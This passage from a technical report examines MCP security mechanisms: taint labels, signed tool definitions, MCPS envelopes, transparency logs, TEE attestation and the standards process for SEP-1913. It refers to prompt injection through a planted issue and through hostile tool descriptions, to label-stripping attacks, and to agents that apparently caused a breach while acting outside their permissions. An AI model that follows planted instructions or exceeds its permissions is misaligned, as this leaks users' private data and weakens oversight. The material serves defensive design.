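com.example.confidentiality=private,com.example.integrity=untrusted
```

Carrying taint labels in baggage has several advantages. The host's code writes the baggage, so planted text can't change it. The format is the same in HTTP, MCP and ACP. When a host passes data from one protocol to another, a label in baggage is more likely to survive than one under a private key, because tracing software can already carry baggage. A system that can't interpret the label can still forward it to one that can.

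However, baggage travels with requests, while the most useful taint labels belong on results. When a stranger may have written an issue, the code host has to send that information back to the host along with the issue. Baggage also describes a request as a whole, so it can't mark one file in a search result as private and the next as public. At best, it could replace SEP-1913's labels on requests.

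Any system along the way may also change the entries. Suppose the host marks a request as private and sends it to a summary agent, which passes the text to a document service. The summary agent could change `private` to `public` without breaking W3C's rules, and the document service could not detect the change.

Labels can disappear even when every system is honest. A system only has to forward all the baggage if it contains at most 64 entries and 8,192 bytes. Above either limit, the system may drop any entries until the baggage fits. An attacker who controls an earlier system could add dozens of meaningless entries in the hope that a later system will drop the taint label to make room. W3C also allows the same key to appear twice, and lets the systems involved agree on whether to keep the first value, the last or both. If the label appears as both `private` and `public`, two systems with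 different rules may enforce different policies.

The label itself can reveal private information. A value such as `health` shows every later system that the request involves medical data, even if that system never receives the text.

A recipient can limit the damage by letting a label from baggage tighten its own default but never loosen it, as a client can with a server's labels. But if someone deletes or weakens a genuine `private` label, the recipient falls back on its default, which may be too permissive. A signature would let the recipient detect a changed label but not a deleted one. To guard against deletion, the recipient would also have to refuse every request without a valid label.

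Labels in baggage are therefore most useful when one company runs all the systems involved. They can help people search traces, or they can trigger an extra warning. To stop a leak to another company, the host still has to check its own copy of the label before it sends the request.

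## What can be proved to someone who does not trust the operator?

Suppose Alice's private plans appear on a public web page. The document service's log contains a request from her chat application to make the page public, while the application's log contains a request to save it as private. Both entries have the same trace ID, so they describe the same call. But each company can edit its own log, so Alice can't tell which entry is wrong. The access token doesn't help either, because the document service received it and could attach it to a forged entry.

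A digital signature would help. The chat application would sign its requests with a private key, and its developer would publish the matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. If the document service had kept a signed request to publish the page to everyone, Alice could conclude that the application sent it, unless someone had stolen the key.

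**A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true.** If a code host signs a result that labels a stranger's issue "trusted", the signature is valid but the label is false. Signing the label still has some value, because the code host can't later blame a gateway for the mistake.

Engineers have proposed signing tool definitions, messages, and records of what happened.

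### Tool definitions that change after approval

A server can change a tool's definition after the user has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. Instructions hidden in the new description can influence the model even if the agent never calls the tool.

A client can detect such changes by pinning, which means saving each definition when the user approves it and comparing it with what the server sends later. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* introduces mcp-context-protector, which pins definitions for any application that uses MCP. It runs between the application and the server, and blocks a new server until the user has reviewed its instructions and tool descriptions. After that, it blocks any tool whose description or parameters change, and blocks the whole server if its general instructions change.

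Pinning doesn't help if the first version was already hostile and the user missed it. Trail of Bits, a security company, also warns that vendors with large services may change their tools often, and that users who have to review every change will start to miss signs of an attack. It suggests that a company's security engineers review the changes in such cases.

Signed definitions let the client check who wrote a new version. Trail of Bits notes that one such design, the Extended Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), needs a key management system, which MCP servers don't need today. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), an individual IETF draft, combines signatures with pinning. The author signs the tool's name, description and argument schema, and can include their own web address. The client verifies the signature, then compares the definition's hash with the one it saved.

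| What happens | Pinning | Author's signature |
|---|---|---|
| The author adds hostile instructions later | Detects the change | Is valid |
| An intruder without the author's key changes the description | Detects the change | Fails |
| The first version is already hostile | Detects nothing | Is valid |
| Another server offers a copy of the signed tool | Detects nothing on first use | Reveals the wrong address, if the author included one |
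| The code changes but the description doesn't | Detects nothing | Is valid |

In Sharif's design, when a tool's definition changes, the client by default alerts the user at the lower trust levels and rejects the tool at the two highest, even if the signature is valid. At those two levels, the client will therefore refuse even an honest correction until someone approves it.

The signed part of the definition leaves out MCP's annotations. A server could change `destructiveHint` from true to false without affecting the signature or the hash, and a client that relies on the hint might stop asking for confirmation before deletions. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, has the same gap because it fingerprints a tool by hashing only its description and schema. Both designs would be safer if they also covered the annotations.

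### The MCPS envelope

MCPS also adds a signature to every message, in both directions. A request to the document service might look like this, with `_meta` left out:

```json
{
  "mcps": {
    "version": "1.0",
    "passport_id": "ap_550e8400-e29b-41d4-a716-446655440000",
    "timestamp": "2026-12-01T06:00:05Z",
    "nonce": "a1b2c3d4e5f647a89b0c1d2e3f4a5b6c",
    "signature": "kX9vT2..."
  },
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
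  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "publish_page",
    "arguments": { "title": "About Alice", "visibility": "private" }
  }
}
```

The sender first puts the message into a canonical form, with the keys in a fixed order and every number written in a standard way. Otherwise, two programs might write the same data as different bytes, and the signature would fail for no good reason. The sender then computes two values:

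```
message_hash = SHA-256(canonical message without the "mcps" field)
signature    = sign(private key, {message_hash, nonce, passport_id, timestamp})
```

If the document service changed `private` to `public` in its copy, the signature would no longer match.

The passport ID refers to an agent passport, a signed document that contains the agent's name, its public key, an expiry date and the web address where the passport is valid. A trust authority issues the passport, and any organization may run a trust authority. The nonce is a random value that the sender uses once. The recipient rejects any nonce it has already seen and, by default, any message more than five minutes old, with an extra minute for inaccurate clocks. Someone who copied a signed payment request from a log therefore couldn't submit it a second time.

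Each side can require a minimum level of trust:

| Level | Requirements |
|---|---|
| L0 | None; a passport that the agent signed itself always counts as L0 |
| L1 | Signed messages and a passport from any trust authority |
| L2 | Signed messages and a passport from an authority the recipient trusts |
| L3 | L2, plus signed tool definitions; the authority has checked that the passport's holder controls the web address in it |
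| L4 | L3, plus authentication of both sides and a live check for cancelled passports; the authority has audited the agent's security |

The rules for these levels are not fully consistent. Sharif requires recipients to treat a passport from an unknown authority as L0, so few passports could qualify as L1. A client's passport must also contain the address of the server it connects to. Alice's chat application doesn't control the document service's address, so under a literal reading of the rules, it could never reach L3.

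More seriously, the draft doesn't fit the current version of MCP. Sharif's revision of 21 August 2026 still has the client and server exchange passports in the opening handshake, which MCP removed in July 2026. Later messages contain only the passport's ID, so a copy of the server that never received the passport can't check the signature. The client could send the passport with every request, but a passport may be up to 8,192 bytes. All copies of the server would also need to share a list of recent nonces, or an attacker could replay a message to a different copy. MCP dropped its sessions partly so that operators wouldn't need this kind of shared storage.

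If a gateway removes a phone number from a result, the code host's signature no longer matches the result. The gateway can sign the shortened version itself, but then the client has to trust the gateway.

Microsoft's specification uses HMAC, a simpler method in which the sender and recipient share one secret key. This detects tampering by anyone who lacks the key. But either holder could have produced the signature, so Alice couldn't tell from it whether the application or the document service had written a request.

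### A registry for every participant

The academic proposal *SMCP* puts more information about authority into each call. A request contains the chain of people and agents who passed on the authority, a risk level and an ID for the whole task. The tool service signs its response and includes a reference to an entry in its own audit log. A registry gives every user, agent, server and dataset a 32-character identity code, and only registered parties may take part.

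An investigator would learn more from this than from an MCPS envelope, which identifies only the sender. But every company would have to join a common registry, while MCPS lets each company choose which authorities to trust.

*SMCP* matches 26 security risks, including prompt injection, to parts of its design, but reports no experiments. Every signature could be valid in the attack through the planted issue, so the policy engine would still need a suitable rule and a correct label to stop the leak.

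CyberSecAI, Sharif's company, has used the name *SMCP* for a different specification, dated a day before the first MCPS draft. That design is close to MCPS and has the same kind of passports.

### HTTP Message Signatures

Remote MCP servers use HTTP, which already has a standard for signatures. HTTP Message Signatures, published by the IETF as RFC 9421 in 2024, lets the sender choose which parts of a message to sign:

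```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: docs.example
Content-Digest: sha-256=:X48E9q...:
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "content-digest");
  created=1796083200;expires=1796083260;keyid="chat-key-1"
Signature: sig1=:LjbtqU...:
```

The `Signature-Input` header names the key, sets an expiry time and lists the signed parts, which here are the HTTP method, the server's address and a hash of the body. If the sender leaves out the hash, the signature doesn't cover the tool's arguments, and the document service could change `private` to `public` without invalidating the signature. With the hash, the signature protects a remote call about as well as an MCPS envelope does, and developers can use existing libraries. MCPS is better for local servers, which communicate without HTTP.

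Websites have begun to use these signatures to identify automated visitors. Until recently, a website mostly had to rely on the name a program reported, which anyone can copy, or on its network address, which may change. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is working on a method in which the operator of an automated client publishes its public keys on its own website and signs each request. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, began accepting such signatures in 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way.

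The signature identifies the company that runs the client, even if the visitor has no account on the website. It doesn't show which user the agent is working for or what task it has. Web Bot Auth requires the signature to cover the website's address but not the request body. This is enough to identify a visitor but not to settle Alice's dispute.

According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed a breach on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably caused it. If the agents' requests had carried a shared, signed identifier, Hugging Face might have known from its own logs whom to contact, which could have shortened the four days between the disclosure and OpenAI's finding.

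However, an agent acting outside its permissions can leave out its identifier, so the network has to add it. A company could route all its agents' traffic through an outgoing gateway that signs every request with a key the agents can't reach. The gateway would have to decrypt the traffic to add the headers, and the company would have to block every other route to the internet. The gateway would sign harmful requests too, so this helps people find the source of an attack but doesn't prevent it.

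### Receipts and transparency logs

A signed request proves what the application asked for, but Alice may also want proof of what the document service did. The service could return a signed receipt containing the time, a hash of the request and a hash of the result. If Alice's application keeps the receipt, the service can't later deny handling the call.

The signed responses in *SMCP* come close to this. An MCPS response is weaker evidence, because its signature covers the request's ID number but not the request's content, and a client may reuse the same ID, such as 3, in every conversation. RFC 9421 avoids this problem by letting a server sign parts of the request along with its response.

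A dishonest service could still leave something out of a receipt, such as an email sending the page to a third company. It could also delete entries from its own log, and an auditor who had never seen them wouldn't notice.

A transparency log makes such deletions detectable. Web browsers already use these logs to catch wrongly issued website certificates. The log's operator hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one root hash remains:

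```
          root
         /    \
      h12      h34
      / \      / \
    r1   r2  r3   r4
```

To prove that record r3 is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of r4 and the value h12. The auditor combines these with the hash of r3 and checks that the result is the published root. For a log of a million records, the proof needs only about twenty hashes. If the operator changes or deletes an old record, the log's root no longer matches the published one.

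The operator could show different roots to different people, so outsiders have to compare the roots they receive. They still can't detect a call that the operator never recorded. The operator can avoid exposing Alice's data by publishing only hashes. It should add random data to each record before hashing it, or someone could guess a short record, such as a salary, and confirm the guess by comparing hashes.

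### Hardware attestation

All these records come from software, and Alice may doubt that the operator runs the software it claims to run. In *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, an article on the Agentic AI Foundation's blog, Siddique (2026) argues that neither authorization nor tracing lets an outsider check what happened without trusting the operator, and that outsiders will need such checks as agents increasingly work across companies.

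His solution uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the machine's administrator. The processor can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code running inside. Anyone can check the statement against the chip maker's public keys.

Siddique describes cMCP, an open-source gateway that works in this way:

1. The agent sends its tool calls to cMCP instead of directly to the servers.
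2. The attestation includes a hash of the gateway's policy, so the operator can't secretly replace the policy later.
3. The gateway checks each call inside the protected environment and allows it, blocks it or removes part of it.
4. It adds each decision to a chain of records and signs a summary that an auditor can check offline.

If the code-hosting attack had gone through such a gateway, an auditor could verify that the gateway allowed the public pull request and which policy it applied. The auditor couldn't tell from this evidence whether the policy was sensible or whether the agent made other calls that bypassed the gateway. Nor could they tell what the code host did with the request, because cMCP doesn't yet cover the tool server.

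The hardware also has weaknesses. Siddique points to TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers used a device that cost less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so attestation is more convincing when the operator rents its machines from a cloud provider than when it owns them and could carry out the attack itself.

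MCP no longer has sessions, and Siddique argues that evidence should now accompany each call. But cMCP still signs one summary per session by default, and deployers have to turn on per-call signatures. Siddique also proposes an open format for the evidence, with commercial authorities to vouch for it, and concedes that these authorities could concentrate power in a few companies.

### Which proposals have working software?

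| Proposal | What it protects | Software | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-context-protector | Tool definitions, by pinning | Beta release | Trail of Bits |
| ETDI | Tool definitions, by signature | Implementation for MCP's Python kit under development when Trail of Bits described it | An independent team of engineers |
| MCPS | Tool definitions and messages | Package from the author's company | One author; individual IETF draft |
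| SMCP (academic) | Responses and log entries | None yet; reference implementations planned | University researchers |
| HTTP Message Signatures | Chosen parts of HTTP messages | Libraries in several languages; in use on the web | IETF standard |
| cMCP | A gateway's decisions | Developer preview | Open-source project |

cMCP can run without special hardware, but an outsider then has no chip maker's signature to check. The project has tested its verifier on genuine evidence from an AMD system at Microsoft's cloud and an Intel system at Google's. Publishing its records in a transparency log was still in progress in July 2026.

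The MCPS draft and software have the same origin. CyberSecAI describes its *MCPS* package as the reference implementation and has a patent pending. Sharif has also prepared an application for the Open Source Security Foundation to take on MCPS as an early-stage project. A second team would need to write its own version from the draft alone to show whether the text is complete. Because the trust levels contain contradictions, that team would probably have to ask Sharif what he meant.

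## Why have some conventions been adopted and others not?

By late 2026, MCP had standard ways to carry an access token and a trace ID, but no standard way to mark data as private or untrusted. One explanation is that the maintainers could copy authorization and tracing from existing standards but would have to invent taint labels. The dates fit this explanation fairly well, but some of MCP's other features don't.

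| Date | Authorization | Trace context | Taint labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OAuth with PKCE in MCP | | Four hints in MCP, about tools only |
| April 2025 | | SEP-414 proposed | |
| June 2025 | Tokens tied to one server | | |
| November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents | | SEP-1913 proposed |
| July 2026 | Check against mix-up attacks | SEP-414 in MCP | SEP-1913 still a draft |
| November 2026 | Delegation on the roadmap | | SEP-1913 not among the accepted proposals |

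The Model Context Protocol project's index dates SEP-414 to 25 April 2025, fifteen months before the revision that includes it. SEP-414 took that long even though it mostly documented existing practice. SEP-1913 was only about a year old in November 2026, so its age alone doesn't show that the maintainers oppose it. The index lists only accepted and final proposals, so SEP-1913 may still be a draft or may have been withdrawn.

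Authorization proposals have moved faster. The `iss` check against mix-up attacks went from proposal to specification in four months, and mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* counts six authorization proposals in the July revision.

### Three advantages that labels lack

OAuth and W3C's trace format were finished standards with working software before MCP existed. MCP's maintainers had to decide how to use them, but did not have to design a login process or a way to number spans.

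Companies can use shared authentication and tracing standards without agreeing on what the contents of a token or trace ID mean. A code host can name a permission `issues:read` and decide for itself what that allows, because the client only carries the token back to the code host. A trace ID is a random number, so it has no meaning to agree on. Taint labels do need a shared meaning, because when one company labels data "private", another company's software has to act on the word.

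Authentication and tracing are useful even if few others adopt them. A server that checks tokens protects its data whatever other servers do, and a host can trace calls to one server even if no others support tracing. Taint labels, by contrast, have no effect until a client acts on them, and one server without labels can lead a cautious host to treat the whole conversation as tainted.

### Where this explanation fails

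MCP has since adopted several designs with none of these advantages. Tasks, for long-running work, and MCP Apps, for interactive displays inside a chat, were new, and both require the client and server to interpret them the same way. The Events proposal, which lets clients subscribe to changes in other systems, is dated 5 October 2026 in the project's index and was final by 28 November, less than eight weeks later.

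The four existing hints are another counterexample, since MCP adopted them even though they were not based on an earlier standard and their meaning is loose. For `openWorldHint`, "external" can mean outside the company's network or outside the user's machine, depending on where the server runs. The hints were perhaps adopted because they came early. Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced the formal proposal process on 31 July 2025, modeling it on those of the programming languages Python and Rust. The hints and the first version of authorization were already in the specification by then, and SEP-1913 has to pass reviews that they did not go through.

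Labels would also help more than the explanation suggests when only a few participants use them. In the attack through the planted issue, the code host's server supplied the untrusted text, the private file and the public channel through which the file leaked. If that server had sent labels and one agent host had enforced them, the labels could have stopped the leak.

Adoption may depend more on whether the company that does the work also benefits from it. A company that checks tokens protects its own data, and one that records traces finds its own bugs sooner. Tasks and Apps let a server's operator offer a better product. But a developer who labels the pages in a document service does extra work so that another company's host can stop a leak, possibly through a third company's tool. This would also explain who wrote SEP-1913. According to the Model Context Protocol project, it grew out of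 gaps that GitHub and OpenAI found while running MCP in production. OpenAI and GitHub's owner, Microsoft, build both hosts and servers, so they would get some of the benefit of their own work.

Three histories are too few to show which explanation is right, especially since anyone explaining them already knows how they turned out. Incentives fit more of the cases than the three advantages do, but early timing may have mattered just as much.

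### From an idea to the specification

Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* describes the current path for a proposal:

1. A working group, which is responsible for one area of the protocol, agrees to sponsor it. If no group does so within 180 days, the Core Maintainers close the proposal as dormant, though the author can revive it by finding a sponsor.
2. The author builds a working prototype. A design document with pseudocode isn't enough.
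3. The sponsor submits the proposal for formal review.
4. The Core Maintainers, who have the final say over the protocol, accept it, reject it or send it back with comments.
5. If they accept it, the author adds the specification text and a reference implementation. A change in how clients or servers visibly behave also needs a conformance test. The sponsor then marks the proposal as final.

According to a slightly newer copy of the guidelines on an unofficial mirror, a Model Context Protocol proposal needs votes in favor from more than half of all Core Maintainers within seven days, so abstentions and absences in effect count against it.

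SEP-1913 may get stuck at step 1 because it concerns two interest groups, Tool Annotations and Security, and interest groups can recommend a proposal but can't sponsor it. The Security group's charter leaves the design of annotations to the Tool Annotations group. Under the guidelines, however, an interest group can start a working group for its idea, and that working group can then sponsor the proposal.

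SEP-1913 keeps its number and its past discussion under the new rules. But it needs a sponsor from a working group or the Core Maintainers before its next formal review, and the Core Maintainers say they will rarely sponsor proposals.

The calendar is now fixed too. In November 2026, the Model Context Protocol project moved to two releases a year, on the last Tuesdays of March and September. For a normal release, the work runs as follows:

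| Time before release | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 months | Planning starts |
| 6 months | The Core Maintainers start reviewing proposals |
| 2½ months | Every proposal for the release must be final and merged |
| 1½ months | The main software kits publish test versions |
| 1 month | Only critical fixes can still go in |

A proposal that misses its deadline waits for the next release. The deadline for the 30 March 2027 release is in mid-January, so at the end of November SEP-1913 had about seven weeks to find a sponsor, pass the vote and complete its text. The 28 September 2027 release is more realistic, as reviews start in late March and the deadline is in mid-July.

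### What the roadmap puts first

*The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) announced five priorities on 22 August. Proposals in these areas get a faster review. The maintainers don't automatically reject other proposals, but these wait longer and need a stronger case.

| Priority | Main work | Relevance to labels, identity and tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging for agents | Long-running tasks and notifications from servers | None directly |
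| One HTTP-based transport | The same transport for local and remote servers | Local servers would get headers, which could carry trace context |
| Agent identity and enterprise security | DPoP, workload identity and token exchange | Continues the work on authorization |
| Improved primitives | Clearer tool results and a way to explore large tool lists | The best opening for labels |
| Better software kits | Clear rules for extensions, and more generated code | Affects how many kits would support a label extension |

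None of the five areas on the list includes taint labels. Kin Lane, who writes about programming interfaces, supports the "existing standards" explanation. In *The MCP Roadmap Is An API Roadmap* (2026), he considers four of the five areas to be problems that developers of web interfaces already know.

The Model Context Protocol project's roadmap, updated on 16 November, notes that most developers haven't adopted the existing annotations that record content's audience and priority. It suggests deprecating them if they aren't useful. That is a bad precedent for SEP-1913, which would add more fields of the same kind.

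The redesign of tool results looks more promising. A server can return the same output twice, once as `content` and once as `structuredContent`, and its developer can't know which version a client will show the model. If the server labels only `content`, a client that uses `structuredContent` may miss the label. SEP-1913 would therefore fit best alongside this redesign, and the working group now forming for it would be a natural sponsor.

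### Five questions for a new annotation

In March 2026, SEP-1913's co-author Sam Morrow helped write a set of questions for judging such proposals. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, offer them as a starting point for the interest group. SEP-1913 does well on some of them:

| Question | Answer for SEP-1913 |
|---|---|
| What client behavior does it enable? | A client can keep private data out of tools that reach outsiders |
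| Does it need trust to be useful? | Partly. A warning is useful from anyone, but an all-clear needs a trusted server |
| Could `_meta` handle it instead? | Yes within one company, but not between unrelated ones |
| Does it help reason about combinations? | Yes, since its fields combine as the agent reads more data |
| Is it a hint or a contract? | A hint, though the client's rule only works if the hint is true |

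A "private" label leads to a clear action, but it is less clear what a client should do with `maliciousActivityHint`. If a server suspects an attack in an issue filed by a stranger, the client could hide the issue, warn the user or end the session. SEP-1913 would be stronger if it named one of these as the default.

SEP-1913 does better than most rival drafts on the question about combinations of tools. A `secretHint` on a file-reading tool describes only that tool, but the danger comes from combining the private file, the stranger's issue and the public pull request.

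The last question causes the most trouble. The project wants the runtime or a similar layer to enforce anything that has to be true, but a sandbox cannot determine who wrote an issue, so the question is a poor test for taint labels.

### Objections to labels and the best replies

**Clients haven't agreed on how to act on labels.** Almost all the hosts that Yao and colleagues examined ignore a hint that a tool is destructive, so a server's developer has little reason to expect them to heed a "private" label. The best remedy is to require one minimum behavior that the project could test clients for, such as asking the user before private data goes to a tool that reaches outsiders. New fields that don't change how messages are validated don't need a conformance test, so SEP-1913 could pass more easily as a set of optional fields, but it would also do less good.

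**Labels take server authors time to add, and how much depends on the service.** A code host already stores which repositories are private, so its server only has to copy that setting into each result. A company database may have no record of which customer notes came from outsiders, and someone would have to add one. Adoption could start with services that already have this information, such as code hosts, mail and shared documents. These also hold much of the data people most want to protect.

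**Users are tired of confirmations.** According to the March review, developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes, while large companies want more annotations than MCP has. Labels on results could reduce the number of confirmation prompts if they replaced cruder labels on tools. An agent that has read only public files could then open a pull request without asking. But strangers can write in most public places, and users would soon tire of a host that asked about everything an agent did after reading such text. The reduction therefore depends on the host hiding untrusted text from the planner where it can.

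**There are too many vocabularies.** The interest group counts six proposals in MCP alone, and researchers have added their own. Metere's proposed extension brings in sensitivity even earlier, when a host decides which servers to admit. Companies also have their own internal categories, which they won't give up for a protocol. They can keep them if each company can translate its categories into a few shared levels. A scheme number like CALIPSO's would show whose categories a label uses.

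**Someone may have to answer for a wrong label.** Suppose the code host marks a salary file as public and the user's chat application publishes it. NHIMG's *Who should be accountable for MCP annotation trust?* puts the responsibility on the organization that chose to rely on the label. This is an industry group's opinion and has no legal force. Assigning responsibility this way would also give hosts a reason to ignore labels. If server authors were responsible instead, they might protect themselves by marking everything private and untrusted, which would make the labels useless. The problem is smaller for a host that lets labels tighten its default rules but never relax them. A company that wants to relax its rules based on a label can assign responsibility in its contract with the server's operator.

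### Do sandboxes and gateways make labels unnecessary?

The strongest objection to putting security in the protocol is that it belongs in the runtime, the software and machines that carry out the calls. Security in the protocol requires every participant to cooperate, whereas a company can install a sandbox or gateway on its own. The Model Context Protocol project itself advises anyone who needs a guarantee against leaks to use network controls or sandboxing. Microsoft's gateway specification lets a gateway block a suspicious response, remove the dangerous part or just record the event.

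In the code-hosting attack, however, a network filter would have let the data through because the address was permitted. A gateway that searches for secrets might detect a password, but a plan to move to South America looks like ordinary text. Either tool would need information showing that the text came from a private repository. The gateway can enforce the rule once it has that information, and a label is the obvious way to supply it.

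Some companies can do without labels if they follow the NSA's advice to separate tools for public and sensitive data, and so can an agent that tests code in a sandbox with no private data. This is the best case against SEP-1913, because these measures work today and don't depend on servers labeling their data correctly. They fail when one task needs both public and sensitive data, such as answering a stranger's bug report after reading the private code it concerns. Companies will differ a lot in how often they face such tasks, and that should decide whether labels are worth adopting.

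### Four routes for a label standard

| Route | What it gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Core specification | The same fields for every developer | Speed, and the chance to correct mistakes easily |
| Official extension | Room to change, and a way to tell who supports labels | Wide coverage, because extensions are off by default |
| Private `_meta` field | Experience in production without anyone's approval | Clients that weren't written for it |
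| Rule set by large hosts or buyers | A commercial reason to fill in the labels | An open choice of vocabulary |

Adding a convention to the core specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most ambitious route, and the project has good reasons to be careful about what it adds. Its deprecation policy cites the project's design principles, which hold that removing anything is "nearly impossible". MCP did once drop a feature, message batching, one revision after adding it. But clients and servers support several versions at once, so a badly chosen label would stay in use for years after its removal.

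An extension can change more freely than the core protocol. But according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, developers have to switch extensions on, and each software kit's maintainers decide which ones to support. This hinders the adoption of security labels more than that of most features, because developers who never think about leaks are also the least likely to switch the labels on.

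But extensions have an advantage over plain fields. A client lists the extensions it supports in every request, so the code host could check whether the client supports labels and refuse to return private files if it didn't. A client could falsely claim support, but the code host would be able to detect older clients that accurately report what they support. Few companies would at first turn away the many customers whose clients don't support labels, although a bank might do so for its own internal servers.

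The software is mostly ready for a label extension. Model Context Protocol's *Extensions* explains that, in the official Python kit, an extension can wrap every tool call on the server, and a client can accept additional forms of result. A label extension could wrap tool calls to add labels without changes to each tool.

An extension starts as experimental, moves to beta with one accepted proposal and becomes stable with another. It can also move from beta or stable into the core specification. The newer version of Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* requires a stable extension to have an independent client and server that work together. This requirement is useful for labels because meeting it would show that someone other than the author can interpret them.

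Extensions can also be quick to draft. The working group on file transfers published a rough design in November 2026 after about a month's work. It had no reference implementation yet but expected to make the design stable before the end of the year. In the design, the client sends a file's name, type and size before the file itself. If no user is present to approve the transfer, the agent's policy decides. A label would be a better basis for that decision than the file's name.

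GitHub and OpenAI could try the private `_meta` field together, with one server that writes labels and one host that enforces them. They would learn how often the labels block harmless work, which is what reviewers most need to know. Trace context took a similar path and kept its old field names because renaming fields that software already uses is inconvenient.

A popular host could also impose a format by admitting only labeled servers to its directory, or a government could require labels in the software it buys. Operators would then lose customers by leaving the fields empty, but they might fill them in just to meet the requirement. A single template already accounts for much of the apparent coverage of MCP's existing hints, and a label copied onto every result would be worse than none if hosts relied on it.

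The best approach is probably to start with a private field shared by a few willing companies, then try an experimental extension, and add it to the core specification only if the results are good. The annotations group already has an experimental repository, so it could start work on an extension without waiting for a release.

### Is any other body closer?

A2A has no standard taint label, while the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a draft of one. The IETF has CALIPSO for labels on network packets, but its recent work on agents concerns identity and delegation. MCP's security group also works with OWASP's generative AI project and the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). The MCP project describes this as work on security guidance for MCP, and guidance can recommend a label without defining its format.

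Unlike SEP-1913, WebMCP's hint for untrusted content is already available to developers and appears in Puppeteer's documentation. But the hint marks a whole tool instead of a single result and covers only trustworthiness, not confidentiality, so SEP-1913 is still the more complete design.
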